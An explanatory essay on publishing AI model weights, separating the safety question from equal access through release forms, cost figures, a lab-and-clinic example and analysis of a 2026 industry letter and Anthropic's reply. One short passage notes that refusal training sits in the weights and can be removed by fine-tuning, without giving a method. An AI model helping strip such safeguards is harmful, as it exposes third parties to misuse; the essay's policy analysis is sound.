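# Publishing AI Model Weights: The Safety Question and the Equal-Access Question

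## What it means to publish a model's weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Some developers offer closed models, keeping the weights private and selling use of the model as a service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from a public website. People disagree sharply about whether developers should publish weights. Supporters expect publication to spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. Critics fear that it gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them and cannot be undone. Both sides make claims about what a developer gives up by publishing and what everyone else gains, and those claims depend on how a model works and what form the release takes.

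### How training produces weights

Training begins with random weights. A computer splits a passage of text into tokens (units of text, often part of a word) and uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. It compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers of leading models repeat this over trillions of tokens, which takes an enormous amount of compute (chips and time on them).

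A further round of training, called post-training, adjusts the same weights using sample answers and rewards for completing tasks. It can change a model a great deal. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model card (data sheet) that the Chinese company Z.ai published with its model, GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. On one test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

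Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can try to remove it by fine-tuning, which is the same kind of training on a much smaller scale. Other safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, monitoring and account closures, are part of the service around the model and are not included in the published weights.

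A model's weights are stored in a file or a set of files. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) reports that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights in 865 gigabytes, and that the same laboratory's V4 Flash has 284 billion in 160 gigabytes. Each weight takes up a little over half a byte on average, because developers round the numbers coarsely to save space. Anyone with enough disk space and time can copy the files, but the model does nothing until somebody runs it.

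### What happens when a model runs

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and turns the user's prompt into tokens. Its chips combine the two in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

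Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Its designers divided much of the network into 896 blocks, and the software selects 16 of them for each token, or fragment of a word, so the model uses only 104 billion weights per token. At the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per weight in use, each token takes about 200 billion operations.

Companies that run models for others generally charge by the token, with a higher price for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, costs $2 and $10, according to *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* in the Panamanian newspaper Metro Libre. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60 at off-peak hours, according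 to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

At these prices, a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and writes 10,000 costs $1.20 with Fable 5.2, 30 cents with Kimi K3.1 Pro and about two cents with V4.1 Flash. This assumes that all three use the same number of tokens, which they won't in practice. Costs rise quickly with agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks and may reread the same material many times. Users who download the weights don't have to pay the developer's prices, but they still have to pay for the computing.

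### The forms of release

A developer has more than two options for releasing a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can decide separately who may have the weights, the data and the code, and for what purposes, and can change these decisions over time. Six forms of release cover most cases.

The most closed option is internal use only. Outsiders cannot use the model and may not know it exists, while the developer can monitor every use of it, retrain it or delete it. Public rankings therefore do not cover every model that laboratories have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the scores of publicly available models and adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

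Vetted access lets approved people or organisations use a model while the weights usually stay with the developer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current example. According to TecAdmin, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and it is open to organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes and to some business customers through a security product. An approved security firm can get help that the public version might block, but Anthropic can still monitor the firm's use, change the model or end the firm's access.

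Vetting is much less effective when approved users receive the weights themselves. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and copies soon spread over file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce.

A public app or programming interface (a channel through which other software sends prompts and receives tokens) gives almost anyone who signs up access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. This is called hosted access. Outsiders can ask the model questions, build products on it and sometimes fine-tune it within the developer's limits. The developer can monitor use, add a filter overnight, replace the model, switch it off or control smaller details of how it works. For example, customers of Fable 5.2 cannot turn off the reasoning that the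 model produces before it answers, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the model available only until 9 November 2027.

Some developers offer weights for download under a restrictive licence. Outsiders can then run the model on any suitable computer, examine its inner workings, fine-tune it and keep their prompts private, but they must follow the licence's conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, allows modification and redistribution but requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. GLM-5.3 also comes under its developer's own licence, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models.

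A developer that has published in this way can sue a user who breaks the terms, if it finds out. By default it no longer sees what people do with the model, and it cannot alter their copies. It can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove theirs, but existing copies will still work. Its best opportunity to limit the model is therefore before publication. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and that the published version solved 81% of the problems in one cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

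A permissive licence drops nearly all the conditions. DeepSeek publishes V4 and V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The developer gives up most of its legal means of objecting to a use, as well as its technical means of preventing one. It can still release a better version, as DeepSeek did with a later revision of V4.1 Flash, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

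Outsiders do modify published models. Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, counts more than 170,000 models built on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

Full release adds the training data and the code. Outsiders can then check what went into the model, repeat the training with changes and, if they have enough compute, build something close to the same model from scratch. The developer loses the secrecy of its methods but no further control over how people use the weights, since it had already given that up by publishing them.

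One model can pass through several of these forms. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Staged release means using such intervals for testing and preparation. The developer can pause or turn back at any step before it publishes the weights, but not afterwards.

### Open weights and open source

In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and share a program's source code. This idea does not fit weights well, because they are produced by training, and nobody can tell how they were made by reading them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, therefore published a separate one for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for others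 to build a substantially similar system. Developers do not have to release all the data, because some of it may be too sensitive to share.

Few well-known models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none supplies the information about data required by the definition. DeepSeek V4 is an example of open weights alone. Its MIT licence is among the most permissive, but does not oblige DeepSeek to disclose the text it trained the model on. Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in September 2025, is an example of open source. The consortium trained it on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

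The difference between open-weights and open-source models matters more to some users than to others. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs the weights and a licence that permits the use. A researcher also needs the training data to check whether a model scored well on a test because it was trained on the questions or, as Kapoor and colleagues note, to trace a bias to its origin. People use the two terms loosely. For example, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 uses "open-weights" in one sentence and "open-source" in the next.

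### Where people run open-weight models

An open-weight model can run on the user's own machines, on computers rented from a cloud company, or at a hosting company that loads the model and sells access to it. Using one through a hosting company is much like using a closed model, because the customer has an account, pays listed prices and sends prompts to someone else's computer.

Such hosting can start quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and by the next day Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten, DigitalOcean and others had announced that they were offering it, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it competes with these companies. DeepSeek faces the same competition, and other hosts have at times charged less than it does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter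 than ever*.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, by Mozilla's count of tokens. This is good evidence that a great many people use open-weight models without downloading them. It doesn't show that these models lead the market, because the count leaves out everyone who goes straight to OpenAI or Anthropic.

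A hosting company can monitor its customers, filter their prompts and close their accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. The original developer can ask the host to help enforce its rules. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another or download the weights.

### The models of late 2026

The frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence, are closed. The strongest available to the public are Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind, about three by Raschka's measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads them, and others include its predecessor Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 with 753 billion weights, and DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1. The split between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight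 model, on 1 December 2026, while Alibaba, which is known for its open-weight models, kept its new Qwen4-Max closed. Most of these open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, but some smaller ones can run on one. PrismML has compressed a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, to 5.9 gigabytes, small enough to fit in an ordinary personal computer's memory. *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (HeadTopics, 2026) describes a demonstration in which this version, working without an internet connection, used software tools 180 times, found and fixed a bug in a program, then tested the fix.

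## Why openness and equal access are separate questions

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3 or of the compressed Qwen3.8-27B, but an ordinary personal computer can run only the Qwen model. So an open model is not necessarily one that everyone can use. Openness describes what a developer has released and on what terms. The release is only one of the things that affect equal access, which concerns how the ability to use a model is spread among people.

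### What people need besides the weights

Five conditions must hold before a model is useful to someone. The developer must have released it in some form. The licence, the law and any rules about age or country must permit the use. The person needs equipment that can run the model, or money to pay someone else to run it. Someone needs the skill to set it up, ask it sensible questions and notice wrong answers. The model must also work well in a language the person reads.

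A person needs all five of these to have effective access. A clinic that can download the weights for free but has no suitable computer, for example, cannot run the model.

Publishing the weights meets the first condition for almost everyone. The exceptions are people with slow connections, since downloading DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 10 megabits a second would take eight days. A permissive licence also removes most of the developer's own restrictions. But publication does not reduce inequalities in access to chips, the skills to use them, or the model's support for different languages.

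People who lack one of the remaining conditions also tend to lack the others. Suppose money, skill and language each rule out half of a population. If the three were unrelated, one person in eight would meet all three conditions. In practice, people with money are more likely to have had a long education and to read English, so the share would be higher, but it would consist largely of people who were already well off. One shortage can also make another worse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that speakers of poorly served languages pay more for the same amount of useful output, and that exchange rate swings make this worse because providers charge in US dollars.

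Openness does not guarantee equal access, but it may help bring it about, because others can work with the published file. Hosting companies can compete to run it cheaply, volunteers can compress it, and a university can fine-tune it for a neglected language. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a similar argument about the Global South. Most countries there cannot train a leading model, but their institutions can download a small one, run it on conventional servers and adapt it to local needs, which partly makes up for the lack of hardware. Whether openness widens access, and for whom, depends on the model and on what other people do after its release.

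*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling a model "available" if its developer has released it and "accessible" if people have what they need to use it. The lead author, Irene Solaiman, is head of global policy at Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, so opponents of openness are not the only ones who make this distinction.

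They divide access along three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to store, run and fine-tune a model. Technical usability covers whether people can operate the model, which depends on its interfaces, tools and speed, the skill required, and whether the provider accepts users of their age and country. Utility covers whether the model's abilities are useful to them, including which languages and kinds of input it handles, how much text it can take in at once and how recent its training data are.

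Solaiman and colleagues compared four of the best language models of early 2025, all since overtaken. Two were open-weight, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, and two were closed, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People could use all four through a ready-made interface. Running either open model on one's own machines required more than $200,000 worth of chips, while the developers of the closed models paid for the chips and charged users by the token. The number of listed languages did not depend on whether a model was open. The developers' documents listed about 70 for DeepSeek v3, 27 for GPT-4, 13 for Claude and 8 for Llama. Swahili appeared on the lists for DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4 but not the other two. A model may handle a listed language badly, so these lists are weak evidence of quality, but they are enough to show that openness does not determine whether a model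 is useful to a given person.

Closed models even have an advantage in usability, because their developers sell them as finished products. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns researchers against choosing a closed model on its reported performance alone, but acknowledges that open-weight models can require a lot of computing power and expertise. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman asked how many people in the room had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves, and far fewer had hosted one.

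### A lab and a clinic

Suppose a university lab and a rural clinic both use AI, and we measure their access by the hours of useful work each gets from it in a month. With free accounts, the lab gets 20 hours and the clinic gets 5. Then a developer publishes the weights of a strong model. The lab has chips and a systems administrator, so its use rises to 90 hours. The clinic has one old computer that runs a small version of the model slowly, so its use rises to only 10. If a foundation instead paid for a hosted service that was simple to use, the lab could get 50 hours and the clinic 40.

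| Invented figures, hours a month | Lab | Clinic | Total | Gap | Lab hours per clinic hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 4 |
| Weights published | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 9 |
| Subsidised hosted service | 50 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 1.25 |

Suppose the clinic needs at least ten hours a month to keep its patient leaflets up to date in the local language. Publication then gives it effective access for the first time, so access is wider than before. Access is also far less equal, since the gap has grown from 15 hours to 80. Reporting only one of these changes will mislead people.

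The hosted service makes access wider and more equal than it was at first, and the clinic would get the same hours whether the model was open or closed. A model can also be open without any gain in access. If the developer had published a model too large even for the lab to run, the figures would have stayed at 20 and 5.

In this example, the gap and the ratio both get worse after publication, but they can move in opposite directions. If publication had taken the lab to 60 hours and the clinic to 20, the gap would have grown from 15 hours to 40, while the ratio would have fallen from four to three. A critic could then cite the gap to argue that inequality had grown, a supporter could cite the ratio to argue that it had shrunk, and both figures would be correct. Anyone who makes a claim about equal access therefore has to say what they are measuring.

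The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because only the hosted service is subsidized. If the foundation spent its money on running the published model for the clinic, the clinic might get its 40 hours while the lab kept its 90. The gap would be 50 hours, much larger than with the hosted service alone, but neither would be worse off than under any other option in the table. So a growing gap is not by itself a good reason to keep weights private. Without the subsidy, taking 80 hours away from the lab would make the two equal, but it would do nothing for the clinic's patients. The gap does show that the clinic still needs help using the model after publication, and that somebody may have to pay for that help.

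### Is an open model a public good?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists usually require a public good to be non-rivalrous, so that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, so that nobody can keep others from using it. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which covers anything that benefits the public. National defence meets both of the economists' conditions, while flats and clothes meet neither and are private goods.

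Published weights are close to a public good in this sense. Copying the file takes nothing from anyone who already has it, and once copies have spread, the developer cannot stop people from passing them on. The weights of a closed model are just as easy to copy, but the developer controls who can use them, much as a cinema can turn people away from a half-empty hall. Economists call goods of this kind club goods.

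The chips remain private goods. Every token takes up time on them, however many people have copied the weights. A host can lower the cost per customer by serving many customers on the same chips, but only until the chips are fully occupied. After that, adding a user means longer waits or more chips. The owner can also turn away anyone who doesn't pay.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, build their case on the difference between openness and equal access. They describe published weights as "inert" until somebody supplies computing, engineering and an interface, and they call the combination an impure public good. One of their comparisons is a lighthouse that shipowners pay for through dues. A better one is a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books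 are still a public good, but people who can't afford a guide get little out of them.

Tan and colleagues consider the objection that public money is unnecessary because commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. They reply that companies can withdraw these services at any time, citing Alibaba's decision to end free use of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but it does not show that commercial hosting fails to give people access now. They propose public funding for what publishing weights leaves out, and point to early versions of this that build on open models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, pools donated compute from several countries to offer free use of models such as Apertus. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open-weight models so that researchers without large machines can examine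 and alter their inner workings.

### The same argument about open data

Michael Gurstein, a Canadian researcher who studied how communities use information technology, made much the same argument about government data. Around 2010, many governments began to publish their records online in the hope of strengthening democracy. Gurstein (2010), in *Open Data*, warned of a "data divide" between people who could make use of the records and people who could not, and thought that providing access would not close it. Gurstein (2011), in *Open*, argued more sharply that openness was necessary but not sufficient, and called the missing element "effective use". He compared open data to a private club that anyone may legally join, but that requires an education, money and technical skills most people don't have.

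His most troubling example, which Clift (2010) passed on to an open-government mailing list in *Gurstein*, came from Bangalore. After officials digitised the city's land records, the researcher Solly Benjamin and colleagues found that the main users were companies and people with middle or high incomes. These users could hire surveyors and lawyers. They searched the records for mistakes and gaps in poorer landholders' titles, challenged those titles and took over land.

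Everyone gained something in the case of the lab and the clinic, but in Bangalore the better equipped used their access against the worse equipped, and some people ended up poorer than before. A gap in access does the most damage when the two sides compete for the same thing, such as land, a contract or a court judgment, and may do none when they don't, as with a lab doing physics and a clinic writing leaflets.

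But the case covers only one city, and it doesn't show that secrecy would have been better for the poor. People with lawyers and connections also have an advantage when records exist only on paper in an office. Gurstein strongly favoured openness and thought the outcome avoidable. He wanted the people who release data to also attend to language, training and the cost of internet access.

Gurstein's other evidence is mixed. In a guest post for the Open Knowledge Foundation, he noted that about 30% of people worldwide, and about 10% in Africa, had internet access at the time. He also quoted a study of WriteToThem, a British website for contacting politicians. Its users were twice as likely as British internet users in general to have a higher degree, and twice as likely to have a high income. He concluded that such sites risked further amplifying people who were already being heard. But the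 same study found that people on low incomes, including the unemployed, were well represented among the users, which he quoted but gave little weight. Later experience supports at least his point about skill. According to the State of Open Data's *Data Literacy*, governments and others have released data faster than people have put it to use, largely because too few people know how to work with it.

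AI models differ from land records in two ways. A model can explain both itself and a land register in plain language, so using it may take less skill than reading a table of data. But running a model takes much more computing power than opening a spreadsheet, which anybody with a laptop can do. Gurstein's argument therefore still applies to AI, but education matters less and equipment matters more, unless somebody else runs the model.

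### How the safety argument differs

The equal-access question concerns people who want to use a model. Publishing the weights also affects people who may never use it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. The safety argument is about these people, and it differs from the access argument at nearly every step.

| | Safety argument | Access argument |
|---|---|---|
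| Who is affected? | Third parties, whether or not they use AI | Would-be users |
| What do we measure? | The harm that the release adds | How effective access is distributed |
| What is the baseline? | What people could already do with closed models and existing tools | What each group could already use, including free and paid hosted services |
| Can the developer undo an error? | Not after publishing, because copies remain. Withholding can end at any time. | Mostly. Somebody can add a subsidy, a service or a language later, though users don't get the lost time back. |
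| What are the remedies? | Testing, removing dangerous training data, staged release, withholding the weights, better defences | Subsidised compute, hosted services, smaller versions, training, support for more languages |

The baselines for safety and access are easy to confuse because both include the closed models people can already use. A release's marginal risk is what a malicious person gains from it beyond those models, while its benefit for access is what the clinic gains beyond its free account. A release can add almost nothing for one of them and a great deal for the other. For instance, a model without safeguards might be no better than a free chatbot at writing leaflets but far more likely to write malware when asked.

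Whether a model is safe to publish doesn't determine whether publishing it would make access more equal, or vice versa, as four hypothetical models show. A small translator that covers hundreds of languages and has no dangerous capabilities would be safe to publish and would probably make access more equal. A harmless protein-folding model that needs a room full of chips would be just as safe, but it would mostly benefit institutions with that much hardware. A model that runs on any phone, in any language, and gives expert help with making a deadly virus would make access about as equal as it can be, but publishing it would be a catastrophe. A huge model that excels at breaking into banks would do little for equal access because few people could run it, and it would still be unsafe to publish because a single well-funded gang could use it.

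Publication can widen the gap between lab and clinic without endangering anyone, and the clinic may gain nothing from a model even if its marginal risk is close to zero. Widder, Whittaker and West, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, observe that powerful actors are trying to shape policy with claims that open AI is good for innovation and democracy, or else that it is bad for safety. Both claims could be true of the same model, or neither could, although people tend to treat them as opposites.

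Some facts bear on both questions. Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for each of their access variables, for open and closed models alike. Cheap tokens help both clinics and spammers. Support for a new language opens a model to its speakers, including malicious ones, in places where nobody may be watching for abuse. A closed model that is easy to use can also help an attacker. Solaiman mentions that the person who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT in planning the attack.

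Gomes calls the equalising potential of open-weight models and their security risks "inseparable", because the same file that lets a country run its own AI also lets anyone strip out the safeguards. This is true of the file, since a developer can't publish it to clinics and withhold it from criminals. But the benefits and risks can still differ in size, and we have to measure both to know whether publishing is worthwhile. A drug's benefits and side effects also come together, but doctors don't treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

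The same fact can matter more for one question than for the other. Equal access depends on what most people can do, especially those with the fewest resources, while harm may depend on a handful of capable people with bad intentions. If running a model takes $200,000 worth of chips, that nearly defeats the claim that publishing it gives everyone access, unless cheap hosting fills the gap. The cost is only mildly reassuring about safety, because it stops a lone teenager but not a government or a large criminal group. It is therefore inconsistent to argue that a model is safe to publish because hardly anyone can run it, and also that publishing it gives everyone access to AI.

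### Equal use and equal control

So far, access has meant use. Many people who favour open models care at least as much about power, and they can object that counting hours of use leaves out power.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies used the word "democratisation" for four different things. Democratising use makes it easier for many people to use AI. Democratising development lets more people help design and build it. Democratising profits spreads the money that AI companies make. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about AI, including who may build, use and share it. These aims can conflict. For example, if the public wants to restrict a model, governing it democratically will make it harder for many people to use.

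The lab and the clinic show only the first of the four. A separate question is who decides how the model behaves. With a closed model, one company decides what the model refuses, when it changes and whose account to close. Once the weights are public, the lab or any hosting company can decide these things for itself, and a health ministry could adapt the model for all its clinics. The clinic may still get only ten hours a month, but no single company has final control over how it uses them. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI when it published the image generator Stable Diffusion, as saying that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. His argument is about control, which figures on hours of use do not measure.

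The objection does limit the case for treating openness and equality as separate. A hosted service can make use more equal without releasing the weights, as the clinic's 40 hours show, but it can't give people equal control over the model, because whoever holds the only copy can always overrule them. For many independent parties to control an existing model, many of them need the weights, which requires openness or something close to it.

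Publishing a model's weights is still not enough to give people equal control over it. Changing a model usually takes more chips and skill than running it. Publication may increase the number of controllers from one to several thousand, most of them companies, universities and governments. For anyone worried about monopoly, that may be the change that matters most. But it makes control more equal among institutions than among people, and the clinic will depend on a ministry or a host to use that control on its behalf. The developer still controls the next model and can keep it closed. Publication also lets other companies earn money from a model without paying its developer, but it gives the clinic no share of what they earn.

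The objection is weakest for governance. Seger and colleagues hold that governance takes precedence over wider use, development and profit-sharing, because these are good only insofar as the people they affect want them. They also note that people can benefit from a tool without using it. A small group of approved researchers might run a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons, while everyone gets the medicines. The precedence they give to governance is open to dispute, since a majority may vote to keep a useful tool from a minority that needs it. It is also unclear which public should decide about weights that can be copied across borders. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions cannot settle matters beyond democratic societies, and suggest assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, perhaps from the whole world.

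Despite these difficulties, publication is not a democratic procedure. Mostaque complained of leaving powerful technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". As Seger and colleagues point out, he was defending the release of his company's models as a way to spread control, and did not address who should make such a decision. A company that publishes its weights decides for everyone, as does one that keeps them private, and publication is harder for a later vote to reverse.

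## How public statements on openness mix the two questions

A decision to publish weights concerns a particular model, but people mostly argue in public about openness in general, crediting it with several benefits at once or blaming it for several harms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releases, objects that openness is "often treated as a goal in itself". Kapoor and colleagues attribute the controversy to philosophical disagreement, confused concepts and poor evidence. The confusion is the easiest to clear up, because splitting a statement into its separate claims removes much of it.

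### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | What supporters of publishing mean by it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Third parties suffer less harm than they otherwise would | Attacks and defences with and without the release |
| Wider access | More people or organisations can use AI in practice | Users who had nothing comparable before |
| Equal access | The differences between users shrink | Use by richer and poorer groups, before and after |
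| Control | Users decide how the model behaves and who sees their data | Cases in which a developer or government could not interfere |
| Competition | Customers can choose among more suppliers | Prices and market shares |
| National advantage | One country gains on another, or depends on it less | Whose companies build on the models and profit from them |

Opponents make the same claims in reverse, for example that publishing weights helps criminals or a rival country. For claims on either side, it helps to ask who is supposed to gain or lose, compared with what, and on what evidence.

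Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response*, a comment to a US government agency, counts fairness among its reasons for calling open models safer. Context Fund wrote that strong evidence suggests open models are safer than closed ones because of efficiencies in science, economics and cybersecurity. Under economics it listed "more equitable distribution", since developers can offer open models at little or no cost.

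The safety claim compares open models with closed ones, and the evidence for it is that many people can share the work of checking an open model. Context Fund added that this helps defenders and builders, who are the majority of users. That may be true, but a small minority can do most of the harm. The evidence for fairness is the low price, which doesn't show who can run the models. Both claims might be right, but neither is evidence for the other.

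### The industry letter of July 2026

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of an open letter dated 24 July 2026. It has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and about 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open models in the name of safety.

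The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify "and run on their own infrastructure". Most people have little or no such infrastructure, so mainly organisations can use the models this way. The beneficiaries they name in the passage on access are all organisations: startups, established businesses, universities and public institutions. The signatories say these organisations can avoid training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. This is believable, and the low prices of DeepSeek and Moonshot support it. But the comparison with frontier prices slightly favours open models, since companies also sell smaller closed models for much less than their best ones.

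Later in the letter, the signatories ask policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. The request is sensible, and by making it they concede that weights are not enough. They also expect AI to reach hospitals, farms and classrooms, but they don't ask for compute for any of these.

They come closest to a claim about equal access when they say that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The few hands are AI companies. If fifty suppliers divided the market instead of five, profits would be less concentrated, but a clinic with one old computer might still be unable to pay any of them.

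The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still go on to write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". One reason they give is that closed models can fail or be misused without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few such models creates a few points of failure. This shows that closed models also carry risks, but not whether they are riskier than open ones.

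Supporters also argue that open models improve safety because many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. In this argument access is a means to safety, so the two questions are connected. But this applies only to access for people who test models. Giving a farmer an open model to plan next year's planting does not improve safety. Supporters would have to show that the additional testers reduce harm by more than the additional attackers increase it.

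The letter contains no figures and cites no studies. It relies mainly on an analogy with open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and, in the signatories' view, showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The argument is weaker for models because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code. The costs also differ. Open-source software depends on contributed labour, whereas training a model takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for, as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

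The title also makes a national claim. Publishing weights does not by itself give the United States an advantage over other countries, because people in Shanghai can download them as easily as people in Ohio. The signatories' better argument is that America gains by using AI throughout its economy, whatever other countries do. That is a claim about wider access within one country, and evidence for it would have to come from the factories and hospitals in question.

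### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In Anthropic's statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open models. He argued that a ban on business use would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

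Amodei agrees that open weights expand access to the AI economy, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He writes that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". This is roughly right about the weights, but a poor clinic cannot afford the compute. He expects businesses, developers and researchers to benefit, so he too is thinking mainly of organisations and professionals, and nothing he proposes would help anyone else to use a model.

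On safety, Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. The signatories had not used the word "necessarily". They wrote only that openness "may" be a path to safety, although they also stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. Amodei offers one alarming example as evidence, and says that testing should decide the matter.

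Since both sides oppose a general ban, their practical disagreement is fairly narrow. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product that the maker can recall, but it is much riskier for weights, which can't be recalled. A badly designed test, though, could keep a harmless model from people who need it. Which rule is better depends on how well tests predict harm and how much harm delay does, and people who agree that open weights widen access could still disagree about both.

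Much of the reply is about Amodei's primary concern, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This concern is separate from whether published weights are safe and who has access to them. He considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights, and thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. His first two proposals address this concern by keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the output of another).

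| Claim | Industry letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Openness may be an important path to it | The opposite is at least as likely, so test before release |
| Wider access | Yes, for businesses, universities and public institutions | Agrees |
| Equal access | Competition keeps the gains broadly shared | Not discussed |
| Control | Customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
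| Competition | More rivalry and lower costs | Agrees for some uses |
| National advantage | Spread open models through the American economy | Restrict chips and distillation |

Amodei called open models a public good on the condition that they lack dangerous capabilities, but two press accounts misstated that condition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that he was describing "less capable" models, and a Hindustan Times editorial, *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, reported that he was describing unrestricted ones. A very capable translation model could meet his condition, while a small model that excelled at designing toxins would not. Either account would therefore mislead readers about which models he thinks developers may safely publish.

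### Claims about control

Many other statements are mainly about control, even when they are phrased in terms of access or safety. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, presents initiatives meant to show that openness can increase people's "agency over AI". The subtitle refers to "a path to long-term independence". The stated beneficiaries are people in general, so the evidence should show whether they gain this agency themselves or an organisation exercises it for them.

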